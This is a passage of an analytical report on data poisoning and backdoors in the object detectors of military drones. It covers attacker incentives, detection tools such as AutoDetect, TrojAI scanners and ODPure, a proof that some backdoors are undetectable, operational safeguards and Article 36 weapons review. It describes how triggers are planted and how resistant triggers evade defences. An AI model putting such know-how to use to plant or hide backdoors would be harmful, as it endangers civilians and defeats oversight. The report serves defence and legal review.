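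*FlyTrap* tested consumer drones at short range, not weapons. Drawing a reconnaissance drone closer might help someone capture it, but a one-way attack drone already flies toward its target, so drawing it closer would protect nobody. Still, the experiment shows that trackers have their own weaknesses, so a misleading pattern might divert even a drone that follows objects without classifying them.

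### What would make poisoning worth the trouble?

Each method makes different demands on the person using it. This comparison concerns a vehicle trying to avoid a drone with a trained detector.

| Method | What it requires | Does it also mislead people? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | Netting, paint or natural cover | Often | Movement, heat or tracks can reveal the vehicle |
| Decoys | Convincing dummies in plausible places | Often | The enemy may learn to recognise them |
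| Jamming | A transmitter suited to the drone's radio link | No, but it can cut off the pilot | Little effect on a drone that needs no link |
| Printed evasion pattern | A pattern that works on the drone's model | Usually not | Sensitive to distance, angle and camera |
| Poisoning | Access to data or the model before the mission | Usually not | Several uncertain conditions must all hold |

For a crew that expects a drone tonight, camouflage and decoys are the obvious choice. They need no access to enemy computers and work against many kinds of drone, and the crew can check the result by flying its own drone overhead. Jamming does little against drones that recognise targets on board, so as these drones spread, armies have more reason to look for ways to deceive their detectors, including poisoning.

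An attacker with enough access to poison a model could often do something simpler. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, given access, ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks academics study. Zhang and colleagues note that an intruder inside a military network could launch more destructive attacks. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a US study of Air Force testing, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against probably most attacks on AI.

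However, deleting files or disabling a server gets noticed, and the victim can start repairs. Poisoning suits an intruder who wants to wait. A state could prepare it in peacetime, when its engineers have time and its enemy's suppliers may be less careful, and leave it unused until a war begins. Visible deception tends to become less effective because defenders can photograph a new pattern and retrain their models on it, but they can't photograph a backdoor's trigger until someone displays it. Zhang and colleagues write that an attack on AI works only once if the defender discovers it, but that attacks that hide objects are especially hard to notice.

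Poisoning can also pay off repeatedly, because every copy of a model has the same fault. In the earlier example with five chances of 50 per cent, suppose that the first two conditions are settled once, when the model is made, and that the other three vary independently from one encounter to the next. The chance of success in a single encounter is still 3 per cent, but the chance of at least one success in ten encounters is

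0.5² × (1 − 0.875¹⁰) ≈ 18 per cent

More encounters can't raise it above 25 per cent, because in three cases out of four the attacker never had a working backdoor.

Another drawback of preparing early is that the backdoor must last until the war. If a developer issues a new model every six weeks, and each update has a 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) of removing the backdoor, the backdoor has a 43 per cent chance of surviving eight updates, or about a year, and a 19 per cent chance of surviving sixteen, or about two years. A backdoor planted directly in the model's weights is especially likely to be lost this way. One planted through corrupted images is more likely to last if the images stay in the training data, because each retraining can plant it again.

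The attacker usually can't test the backdoor on the enemy's current drones without risking discovery, so can't know whether it still works. A commander would be reckless to send tanks forward on the assumption that enemy drones will ignore them. Poisoning is therefore a poor replacement for camouflage, though it could be used alongside it.

In any single engagement, simpler deception is much more likely than poisoning. Poisoning is most plausible when a state has long-term access to a supplier or a shared dataset and wants its own vehicles to escape detection, since it can put the trigger on them itself. Poisoning meant to make an enemy's drones attack their own side is less plausible.

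## Can poisoning be found before use, and what limits the harm?

Developers can find some poisoning before a drone flies, but no current test can show that a model is free of it. They can check the training data, the finished model, and the model's behaviour when it receives images. Access often determines which of these checks are possible. A developer who fine-tunes a public model can inspect its weights, but usually not the images its publisher trained it on. The buyer of a sealed product may only be able to give it images and examine its outputs.

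### Searching the training data

Liezenga and colleagues at TNO designed AutoDetect to find images with pasted-in patches before anyone trains a detector on them. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar kinds of picture well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a strange patch should leave a large error. The method has four steps:

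1. The developer trains the autoencoder on ordinary photographs. TNO used COCO, and found that training on images from the dataset under test did not improve the results.
2. The autoencoder rebuilds a small sample of clean images from the dataset under test. The software measures the error at each pixel and averages it inside a window of 25 × 25 pixels, which it slides across the picture one pixel at a time.
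3. The software fits a bell curve to these averages, to describe how large the error normally is.
4. For each new image, the software finds the window with the largest average error. It flags the image if that error falls in the upper tail of the curve, for example the top 5 per cent.

Measuring the error by region matters because a patch is small. A 25 × 25 pixel patch covers only 0.6 per cent of a 320 × 320 image. If the error on the patch is ten times the normal level, the average error over the whole image rises by about 5 per cent, which could easily be chance, but the average in the window that covers the patch rises tenfold.

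TNO measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned image higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the military images of MilCivVeh, AutoDetect reached 0.941, while two alternatives, PAD and PaDiM, reached 0.902 and 0.538.

PaDiM was designed for factory inspection, where every picture shows nearly the same product, so it is poorly suited to varied photographs of vehicles. PAD is a better alternative to AutoDetect. It needs no clean sample, and it scored 0.902 on the military images, close to AutoDetect's 0.941. TNO gives no margin of error, and the test images were only part of a dataset of 1,456, so the gap may not mean much. AutoDetect's advantage was much clearer on two sets of everyday photographs, where it scored 0.965 and 0.970 and PAD scored 0.633 and 0.725. AutoDetect also ran much faster.

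The main test suited AutoDetect, because the window was exactly as large as the patch. A real defender would not know the patch's size. When TNO tried patches much smaller than the window, the AUROC fell to about 0.5. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that such small patches may not poison a model effectively, but their own attacks give this little support, since they showed no clear relation between patch size and success.

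AutoDetect also looks only for patches. False labels do not change the pixels, and TNO does not expect the method to work well against poisoning without patches. The team did not test whether a detector trained on the remaining images would be safe, which is what a developer most wants to know.

### Why most alarms would be false

Half the images in TNO's test were poisoned. In a real dataset the share could be tiny, and then even a good detection method produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 200 of 100,000 images are poisoned, and a method catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. It would flag 180 poisoned images and 4,990 clean ones. These rates are invented, but not unfair to AutoDetect. On one set of everyday photographs, half of them poisoned, it was right 95 per cent of the time, so its miss and false-alarm rates added up to 10 per cent.

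| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Clean images | 4,990 | 94,810 | 99,800 |

Only 180 of the 5,170 flagged images are poisoned, or about one in 29. The number of flagged images doesn't reveal the attack either, because a clean dataset of the same size would produce about 5,000.

The method would still cut the time a person needs to check the images, at ten seconds each, from 278 hours for the whole dataset to about 14 for the flagged ones. Comparing the flagged images would also help, because a pattern that appears in 180 of them is easier to notice than a pattern in one. Deleting them all unseen would be quicker but could harm the detector. The clean images that an autoencoder flags may well show rare vehicles or unusual weather, and a military detector should be trained on those examples.

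The 20 poisoned images that the method misses would stay in the dataset, and it is unknown whether they could keep a backdoor working. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few in their experiments on language models, but no comparable threshold is known for detectors.

### Searching the finished model

In 2020, TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, began looking for backdoors in trained models. Research teams wrote software to estimate the probability that a model contained a backdoor, and evaluators ran it on models the teams had not seen. IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, explain that the programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often get their models from outside and can't see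 the training data.

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without showing it any images. It is quick, but works best on small models and when the developer has similar clean and poisoned models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that reliably produces the same wrong answer when added to ordinary images. It takes more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

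Detectors make the search harder because they produce many possible boxes. According to the report, several older scanners needed 50 hours on average for a single detector, while the rules of one round allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds with a scanner called ODSCAN. It first picks the pairs of classes that an attack most likely involves, such as "lorry" and "tank". It then places a trial patch near objects of one class and adjusts the patch step by step to push the detector towards the other class. Finally, it checks how often the patch works and how high the confidence scores of the false boxes are.

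The best AUROC for finding backdoored detectors was 0.96 in a 2022 round and 0.93 in a harder 2023 round, which used more varied datasets and model designs. These are good scores, but ODSCAN, the 2023 winner, was far ahead of the runner-up, so a developer shouldn't expect every scanner to do as well. Reese and colleagues also found that many scanners were sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained, which is a reason to doubt that the scores would carry over to an unfamiliar military detector.

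False alarms were a persistent problem. In the 2022 detector round, at least half the teams misjudged 8 of the 72 clean models, or 11 per cent. In most of the first twelve rounds, the figure was between 4 and 14 per cent. This may be because clean models also learn spurious correlations, or shortcuts, and a scanner may mistake a strong one for a planted backdoor. Such an alarm still has some use, because an enemy could exploit the shortcut in an evasion attack, which gives the developer reason to fix it.

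In some rounds, the evaluators found that clean models misjudged as poisoned had also received more adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a model resist evasion attacks. This is only a correlation, but if the training caused the misjudgements, protecting a detector against evasion would make it harder to check for poisoning.

Scanners may miss weak backdoors more often than strong ones. The four best scanners in one language-model round all scored a perfect 1.0. When the evaluators tried them on models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the worst result was roughly as good as guessing. The test included only 12 such models, and in an earlier language round weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. Even an unreliable backdoor could do serious damage if thousands of drones carried it.

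A developer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem, because some of the fault may remain after a repair. Retraining a trusted starting model on checked data would be safer, but it costs more, and the developer may have neither the model nor the data.

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners cannot solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can deliver a model with a backdoor that no efficient test will find. "Efficient" has a technical meaning here: the test's running time may grow only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. For every efficient test,

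| P(alarm on the backdoored model) − P(alarm on a clean model) | ≤ a negligible amount

In other words, the test does practically no better than a coin toss.

The proof covers two constructions. The first can add a backdoor to any classifier, and it assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature, an assumption online banking also relies on. The trainer builds in a hidden check that changes the model's answer only when the input contains a valid signature, which only the trainer can produce. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers has no practical way to find even one input that triggers the backdoor, but someone who examines the model's internal structure might notice the check.

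The other construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and training data. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for certain simple networks built on randomly chosen features. They also assume that particular mathematical problems, one of them related to a modern kind of encryption, cannot be solved efficiently.

In both cases the attacker controls the training. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who only slips images into a dataset. It also applies to exact inputs to a classifier, whereas a sign on a vehicle reaches a drone's detector through dust, glare and video compression, which could easily spoil a digital signature. The proof therefore doesn't show that the backdoors in the experiments on military vehicles are undetectable. If its assumptions hold, it does rule out a general test that can certify any model from an untrusted trainer. Removal may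 still be possible. According to Reese and colleagues, work by Goldwasser and others provides evidence that a developer can weaken backdoors without first detecting them perfectly.

### Why a good test score proves little

Suppose a detector makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below roughly 0.1 per cent, but only in conditions like those they tested.

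A backdoor can escape detection because of this condition. If none of the 3,000 images contains the trigger, a model that fails whenever the trigger appears is just as likely to get a perfect score as a sound model, so the score isn't evidence of whether the model has a backdoor. Testing on another 30,000 images without the trigger wouldn't change that.

Testers could look for a trigger by adding signs to the images, but they might have to try many combinations. Some triggers in the TrojAI models worked only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour. Testing 20 signs in 10 colours and 10 positions on 10 types of vehicle means 20,000 combinations, which is manageable. If the backdoor works 90 per cent of the time, two independent tries per combination would reveal it with 99 per cent probability, and at 30 images a second the whole test would take about 22 minutes. But the test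 works only if the trigger is one of the 20 signs.

A trigger may be something that exists naturally in the world but appears only when the adversary wants to manipulate the model (IARPA, 2024). IARPA gives the example of a classifier that separates possible soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. Testers may see a trigger like this and have no reason to test it, because it looks ordinary.

### Cleaning the image in use

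If a defence works on each incoming image, no one has to guess the trigger. ODPure, which Zeng and colleagues published in September 2026, tries to destroy any trigger in the image while preserving the real objects. It needs no access to the detector's weights or training data.

The software makes 45 damaged copies of each image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths. A generative model trained to restore poor pictures repairs each copy. The detector then runs on all 45 repaired copies and draws boxes around the objects it detects. The software groups boxes of the same class that lie close together, keeps only groups with at least ten boxes, and reports the box with the highest confidence score from each.

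The voting works because damage affects triggers and real objects differently. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on a disappearance backdoor, blurring was the most effective single kind of damage, cutting the attack success rate from 99.9 to 34.5 per cent, while some other kinds hardly changed it. Detection of ordinary objects declined more evenly across the kinds of damage. A real lorry therefore tends to reappear in many of the repaired copies, while a false tank appears in only a few.

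Liezenga and colleagues describe another method for finding poisoned images, TRACE, which relies on detections staying more consistent on poisoned images than on clean ones when the background changes. This is compatible with the apparently opposite effect of blur, because a new background leaves the trigger intact and blur does not.

Zeng and colleagues tested ODPure on two detectors and two sets of everyday photographs, and also against a trigger chosen to resist it. The table shows the range of attack success rates.

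| Induced error | Standard trigger, no defence | Standard trigger, with ODPure | Resistant trigger, with ODPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 88–95% | 2–17% | 53–73% |
| Disappearance | 69–100% | 19–28% | 24–56% |
| False detection | 65–100% | 0% | 37–57% |

ODPure removed the false detections caused by the standard trigger and repaired much of the other damage. In the worst case, misclassification had reduced one detector's mean average precision to 0.4, and ODPure restored it to 52.0, close to its normal 52.8. Disappearance was harder to undo, so a vehicle with the trigger would still go undetected about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

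The resistant trigger succeeded much more often. Zeng and colleagues write that ODPure still cut its success by over 60 per cent, but the largest reduction in their detailed results is about 56 per cent. An attacker who knows about the defence could therefore keep a useful backdoor. The tests used digital triggers on photographs that were not taken from drones. A restoration model that generates plausible detail might also alter the appearance of a distant vehicle only a few pixels long.

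Speed is a more immediate obstacle. ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, during which the Swedish test drone would fly 300 metres at its reported speed. Even with the tenfold improvement the researchers hope for, the drone would fly 30 metres while each image was processed. For now the method is better suited to checks on the ground. One card could process 10,000 images in about 42 hours, and people could then check the images where the detector's output had changed.

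### Keeping records and recalling a model

Since a backdoor can escape all these searches, developers and commanders also need ways to limit the damage. Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence because no single safeguard is enough.

The search for poisoning usually starts with records of where data came from. *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies issued in May 2025, advises developers to track the origin of data, verify its integrity with cryptographic hashes and sign approved changes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is altered. It can show that a picture is the same one a drone crew submitted, but not that the crew, or the annotator who labelled the picture, was honest or right.

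Keeping good records takes staff time, and a strict rule requiring them would exclude footage with no recorded history, including most of what people post online. The records are most useful once someone has found a problem. If an annotator turns out to have worked for the enemy, the developer can look up which models used that person's labels and which drones carry those models. Weapons reviewers can ask to see the same records.

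A commander who hears of one bad batch but can't tell which drones it affected may have to ground every drone or none. Even a precise recall in wartime takes drones away when units need them. The developer can go back to an older model, but it may not recognise newer vehicles and may have learned from the same bad images. A recall also can't reach a drone that is already flying without a radio link.

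The decision to recall a model will often rest on suspicion. An investigation like the one in FIRA may support it, but only if the drone sent back enough data. An enemy could also spread a rumour about a backdoor to get an uncompromised fleet grounded. Having a replacement model ready from a separate source would make it much easier to recall a suspect model early.

### Second opinions from models and sensors

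A drone can run two detectors and attack only if both report a military target. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of carrying a backdoor that makes it mistake marked lorries for tanks. If the detectors are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.01 per cent, and the same marking would also have to trigger both. If they were built from the same pre-trained model, the chance may be close to 1 per cent, even if they are sold under different brands, because one corruption could affect both.

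The second detector needs computing power and electricity on a small aircraft. Requiring both detectors to agree also means missing some real targets. If each detector independently finds 90 per cent of tanks, only 81 per cent will be found by both. As with two sensors that must agree, a backdoor that hides tanks has to work on only one of the two detectors.

For civilians and friendly forces, the rule should be reversed, so that a warning from either detector stops the attack. This keeps a backdoor in one detector from hiding a protected person or vehicle. But more attacks will be cancelled, and an enemy who learns the rule could imitate whatever causes a cancellation.

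A second sensor, such as a thermal camera, provides separate evidence only if separate software interprets its images. If one poisoned model combines the images from both sensors, it may learn to ignore the thermal ones when the trigger is present. The second sensor's extra weight and price are also harder to justify on a drone that will fly only once.

### Limits on where and what a drone may attack

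An engagement rule can confine attacks to a certain area and period without relying on the detector. A drone that may attack only inside a two-kilometre square during one hour can't hit a village ten kilometres away, whatever its detector reports. But the limit depends on navigation, which jamming or false satellite signals can disrupt. It also doesn't protect a civilian lorry that drives into the square, and it prevents the drone from attacking military targets outside the square.

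A limit on target type sounds equally strict but is much weaker against poisoning. If the rule allows attacks only on tanks, and the backdoor makes the detector label a lorry as a tank, the rule permits the attack. The limit needs some evidence that doesn't come from the detector's label. Size is one possibility, because the formula for estimating range also works in reverse:

real length = distance × length in the image ÷ focal length

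Suppose an independent sensor measures a distance of 150 metres, the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, and the supposed tank is 30 pixels long in the image. The object is then about 4.5 metres long, which is too short for a seven-metre tank. This check takes little extra work if the drone already measures distance, but it can't tell a tank from a lorry of the same length.

Commanders can also limit the number of drones that use a new model at first. If only 20 drones in a fleet of 10,000 use it at first, a fault that appears early will affect at most 20. However, this slows the response to new enemy equipment, and an attacker who can wait could avoid showing the trigger until the whole fleet has the model.

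### What the person confirming an attack can see

Human confirmation protects against poisoning only if the person has evidence that didn't come from the poisoned model. If the screen shows only a map position and "tank, 0.97", the operator can judge whether a tank is likely to be there, but not whether this object is one. The high score may encourage approval, though in the BadDet experiments the false labels also came with high confidence.

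Suppose a backdoor labels 100 civilian lorries as tanks. An operator with clear video might recognise, say, 80 of them as lorries and refuse those attacks. An operator who sees only the labels has no reason to treat any of the 100 lorries differently from real tanks.

The order in which the operator sees information may also matter. An operator who first reads "tank" may look for features that fit the word. The software could instead show the unmarked video, ask the operator to name the object, and only then reveal the detector's label. If the label differed from the operator's answer, the attack would stop.

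This takes trained people, a working video link and time. If one operator supervises 20 drones, and each proposes a target once a minute, the operator has three seconds per decision. In that time most people could do little more than accept the label. Jamming may cut off the video, and at long range a lorry may be too small or blurred for anyone to identify. A rule that forbids attacks in such cases would prevent some wrongful strikes, but it would also let real tanks escape.

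## What should a weapons review ask about poisoning?

Before a drone enters service, someone has to decide whether safeguards like these are good enough, and most states have a legal duty to make part of that decision in a weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

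Because of the words "some or all", a review can restrict a weapon to the circumstances in which it is legal. A state can't field the weapon at all if every use of it would be illegal. The same detector may be acceptable over an empty trench line but not over a busy road.

### Who has to review, and who does

Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, counted 174 parties to the Protocol and 22 states outside it, including the United States, Israel, India, Iran and Turkey. Russia and Ukraine are parties, so Article 36 applies to Russia's V2U and Ukraine's AI-guided drones.

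The United States and Israel review new weapons, but neither accepts that Article 36 obliges it to. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, quotes a US statement that the article does not reflect customary law, the unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow it and believe they must. The US reviews weapons under Department of Defense policy, which a later government could change without believing it had broken international law. Israel told a 2016 meeting on autonomous weapons that reviews are the best way for a state to make sure its weapons are lawful, but did not call them a duty.

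Some lawyers derive a duty for these states from Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that a state fails to take a reasonable step against violations if it fields military AI without assessing whether it can use that AI lawfully. Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review, but a narrower one that covers only the law of armed conflict and need not happen until just before fielding. For poisoning, the bigger drawback is that the review can start so late, because by then nobody may be able to trace where the training images came from.

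Writers often repeat that fewer than 20 states are known to review new weapons. Buchan does so too, but his source is a commentary from July 2019. Jevglevskaja's more recent count is at least twenty, and it is better documented:

- Nine states had confirmed their review procedures to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) by 2006. They were Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.
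- Jevglevskaja interviewed the responsible officials in Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland.
- Argentina, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Mexico and Russia have said in weapons talks that they comply with Article 36. Denmark has also published its rules.
- Israel presented its approach in 2016.

"About twenty" is therefore a fairer figure, though for several of these states the evidence is little more than their own statements. Roughly one party in ten, then, is known to conduct reviews. Ukraine isn't on the list, but it may review weapons without saying so. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, 2024), a report on a Sydney meeting of experts from eight states, still calls the practice "far from universal".

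### Does the review cover the detector?

A review that looks only at the airframe and the warhead will miss a backdoor in the software. Buchan treats a sensor or software as part of a weapon system if it is critical to making an attack possible. He cites the Netherlands and Switzerland, which say that a review of a missile must also consider its targeting sensor. A detector that chooses a drone's target clearly meets Buchan's test, and one that corrects a pilot's aim probably does too.

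Software that only suggests targets to people can still count as a "means" of warfare, which Buchan defines as equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. He includes Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that propose targets in Gaza, even though human officers make the final decisions. By the same reasoning, Article 36 would cover the target-detection system in Ukraine's DELTA.

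The United States uses a narrower definition. It reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 US Army regulation limits a system to components that directly injure people or damage property. A literal reading could exclude targeting software, although a reviewer can hardly judge an autonomous drone without examining that software.

None of these definitions covers a dataset, so nobody has to review the Ukrainian Avengers dataset as a weapon. Its images matter legally only as evidence about each model that a company trains on them. Dozens of reviewers might therefore ask about the same labels, or they might all assume that someone else already had.

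The duty to review a weapon starts as soon as a state studies it. Buchan thinks a review at this stage can be light and should become more thorough during development. Even in a light review, the state can ask the developer to keep records of the data. A state that buys a finished drone must conduct its own review and can't rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another state's conclusion.

### Normal use and a hidden fault

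Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, not by every possible misuse. A rifle isn't illegal just because a soldier could shoot civilians with it. A backdoor is hard to judge by this standard because it doesn't show in normal conditions. Goussac and Liivoja write that weaknesses such as a model trained on manipulated data make a weapon's effects harder to foresee.

An attack that exploits a poisoned model still occurs during the drone's normal use, even though the poisoning is enemy sabotage, because "misuse" refers to what the weapon's own user does with it. When a trigger sets off a backdoor, the crew is using the drone as intended, and enemy attempts to deceive it are normal in any war.

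A better objection is that an enemy agent could also tamper with the fuses of artillery shells, and nobody expects a lawyer reviewing a shell to rule this out. The manufacturer's quality control deals with it. However, inspectors can take apart a sample of shells to check the fuses, while no inspection of a model's weights can reliably show that the model has not been corrupted. A corrupted model can also be in every drone at once. It therefore seems reasonable to expect reviewers to ask about poisoning wherever outsiders could have reached the data or the model, but not to consider every possible plot.

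In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Vestner and Borgesano similarly argue that states needn't foresee all misuse but must be more diligent with AI that learns, because what it learns may be unpredictable.

Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that it wasn't clear that any proven method existed for testing systems that may respond differently to the same test. A detector with fixed weights normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, but testers can still miss a backdoor because they don't know which image would trigger it.

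### A question of distinction or of security?

Poisoning can cause some errors that would kill civilians and others that would only spoil a military operation. The rule of distinction, which allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, is relevant to some of these errors.

| Induced error | Who is mainly in danger | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian lorry taken for a tank | Civilians | Distinction |
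| Phantom target reported | Whoever is at that spot | Distinction, if a house or a civilian is there |
| Civilians near a real target overlooked | Civilians | Proportionality: would the harm to them be excessive compared with the military advantage? |
| Friendly vehicle taken for hostile | The drone's own side | Not distinction, which doesn't protect a state's own soldiers |
| Enemy tank overlooked | The drone's own side | None under these rules |

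Poisoning is most plausible when a state wants to hide its own vehicles, which would produce the error in the last row. A legal review that covers only distinction would therefore miss the most likely form of poisoning, so someone else has to look for it on purely military grounds.

This is one argument for leaving the whole subject to security testers. Another is that Article 36 requires a legal assessment, and Buchan says it doesn't require a technical review of a weapon's efficiency. It is also doubtful whether a hidden fault violates the rule of distinction, which is about what an attack is directed at. A commander who has good reason to trust a drone and sends it against tanks hasn't directed the attack at a lorry if the drone hits one instead.

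But how good that reason is depends partly on the review. Buchan compares a soldier who fires into a wood just because she hears rustling with one who has intelligence that the enemy is about to attack from there. The first attack is probably indiscriminate and the second probably isn't, although both soldiers fire at something they can't see. Similarly, a commander who launches a drone whose training data nobody has checked has a weaker reason than one who has seen the evidence, even if the two drones are identical.

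With an autonomous weapon, there may also be nobody to apply the rule of distinction during an attack, which is normally the job of commanders and operators. Vestner and Borgesano argue that when a system makes these targeting assessments by itself, the review has to take account of the rule beforehand.

Whether poisoning is treated as a legal or a security matter also affects whether a decision-maker can overrule advice about it. *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), an earlier Lieber Institute article by Goussac and Liivoja, says that a legal finding that the expected use of a weapon is unlawful should override any advice in favour of using it. A decision-maker may, however, weigh technical and operational advice against other aims. If poisoning is only a security matter, a minister who needs drones quickly can weigh the risk to civilians against other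 concerns and accept it.

Security engineers should run the tests on all five errors, and reviewers should decide whether the results are good enough where civilians are at risk. Reviewers must then be able to require more evidence from the engineers.

### When the detector changes every month

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and a detector may get new weights many times a year. Lawyers disagree about how many of these updates need a review.

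Buchan thinks an existing weapon becomes new only after a material change. A state must review software that passively defends its network again if the software gains the ability to pursue attackers on their own networks, but it needn't review an AI-enabled drone again if the drone is made smaller and lighter to save fuel. He concludes that Article 36 doesn't require continuous review. The text supports him, since it lists the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a weapon but not its time in service.

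Australia's 2024 guide says that the review of autonomous weapons will run from their inception through their time in service. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, whom Buchan cites as opponents on this point, also favour review throughout a weapon's life. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, Copeland divides review into three stages. Reviewers first tell the designers what the law requires, then determine before the weapon's first use whether it is legal, and finally monitor whether it remains legal during the conflict.

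National rules differ less than this debate suggests. An internal Australian Department of Defence rule also refers to weapons that are new or "materially modified". Belgium reviews a weapon again when a modification alters its function, an officer wrote on an ICRC blog in 2016. That same year, Britain said it would review any change in a system's use or capability. This is stricter than Buchan's test, at least on paper.

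Suppose a developer updates a drone's detector every month. In January the developer adds 2,000 new pictures of vehicle types that the detector already knows, which isn't a material change. In March the developer adds pick-up trucks to the list of targets, which is material because civilians drive them too. In June a batch of corrupted images enters the training data. The list of classes and the detector's performance on clean data stay the same, so the update looks just like the one in January. It is a very material change, but no one orders a review because the corruption hasn't been noticed.

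A single review of the first model can't catch this, and repeating the full review every month might not either. If reviewers look at the same clean test results each time, they will approve the June model every time. It would also be slow. If each review takes a team six weeks, a year's updates would need 72 weeks of work, and soldiers would meanwhile keep using an old model that misses new enemy vehicles.

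A practical approach is to review the method of updating as well as the first model. The reviewer could approve in advance any update that uses only data with complete records, keeps the same list of classes and the same pre-trained model, and passes a fixed set of tests. Any other update would need a new review. Buchan could accept this if "material" covered changes in where the data or model comes from as well as changes in what the drone can do. Engineers would do most of the monitoring that supporters of lifelong review want. Corrupted images could still come from a trusted source, so this approach reduces the June problem but doesn't solve it.

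Goussac and Liivoja suggest that Common Article 1 is a more natural basis than Article 36 for reviewing weapons that change after fielding, because it isn't limited to "new" ones. They may be right, but Common Article 1 is much vaguer, so a busy ministry could easily decide that it is already doing enough.

### What American and British rules add

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, comes closer to addressing poisoning than Article 36 does. The January 2023 edition requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. It lists infiltration of the industrial supply chain as a possible cause of failure, and it requires renewed testing when a system changes after its first operational tests. Certain autonomous weapons also need a legal review before development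 and again before fielding.

But the directive doesn't prescribe a test for backdoors. A programme could test its drone against camouflage, decoys and jamming, and reasonably claim to have covered countermeasures, without anyone examining the training data.

British policy is similarly general. JSP 936 of November 2024, the Ministry of Defence's main rules on AI, implements a set of principles, one of which requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". A reviewer could cite this when asking for evidence about poisoning, but the principle doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. Britain also reviews equipment that another state's forces already use, even if that state has reviewed it.

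### A fictional review

Suppose a state party to the Protocol wants to buy 2,000 one-way attack drones. The detector recognises tanks, armoured carriers, military lorries, civilian lorries, cars and people, and the engagement rule allows attacks on the first three. The supplier plans monthly updates. The figures in this example are invented.

The reviewer first asks where the data came from. The supplier fine-tuned a public pre-trained model on 200,000 images. The state's own drones took 120,000 of them, and the records name the crew and the annotator for each one. A broker sold the supplier another 50,000, without the annotators' names. The remaining 30,000 came from the internet with no records.

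The reviewer asks the supplier to retrain the model without the internet images. The retrained model finds 90 per cent of tanks, down from 92 per cent, which the air force accepts. Independent annotators then relabel a random 3,000 of the broker's images, which takes about a day, and find no false labels. The reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 0.1 per cent of the broker's labels are false. That could still mean almost 50 false labels among the broker's 50,000 images, and nobody knows whether 50 would be enough to plant a backdoor in a detector. Relabelling also can't reveal an attack that leaves the labels correct.

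Next, the reviewer asks what has changed since the supplier first demonstrated the drone. The supplier lists five versions of the model. Before the third version, a subcontractor replaced the program that prepares the images for training. The supplier didn't mention this at the time because the test scores stayed the same. At the reviewer's request, engineers compare the labels before and after the new program processes them and find no differences.

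A team with no ties to the supplier then tries to make the detector fail, using images from the state's own trials instead of the supplier's. The team varies the markings on civilian vehicles. The detector normally mistakes 5 in 1,000 civilian lorries for military ones, but 40 in 1,000 when the lorries carry one common civilian marking. The team can't tell whether somebody planted this fault or the model learned it by accident.

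Whether the fault was planted makes no difference to the legal review, because the people in the lorry have the same protection either way. It matters a lot to the security service, because a planted fault would mean that an enemy had access to the supplier and may have planted others. The supplier adds correctly labelled pictures of lorries with the marking and retrains the model, and the error rate returns to 5 in 1,000. The team has to run all its tests again because this is now a different model.

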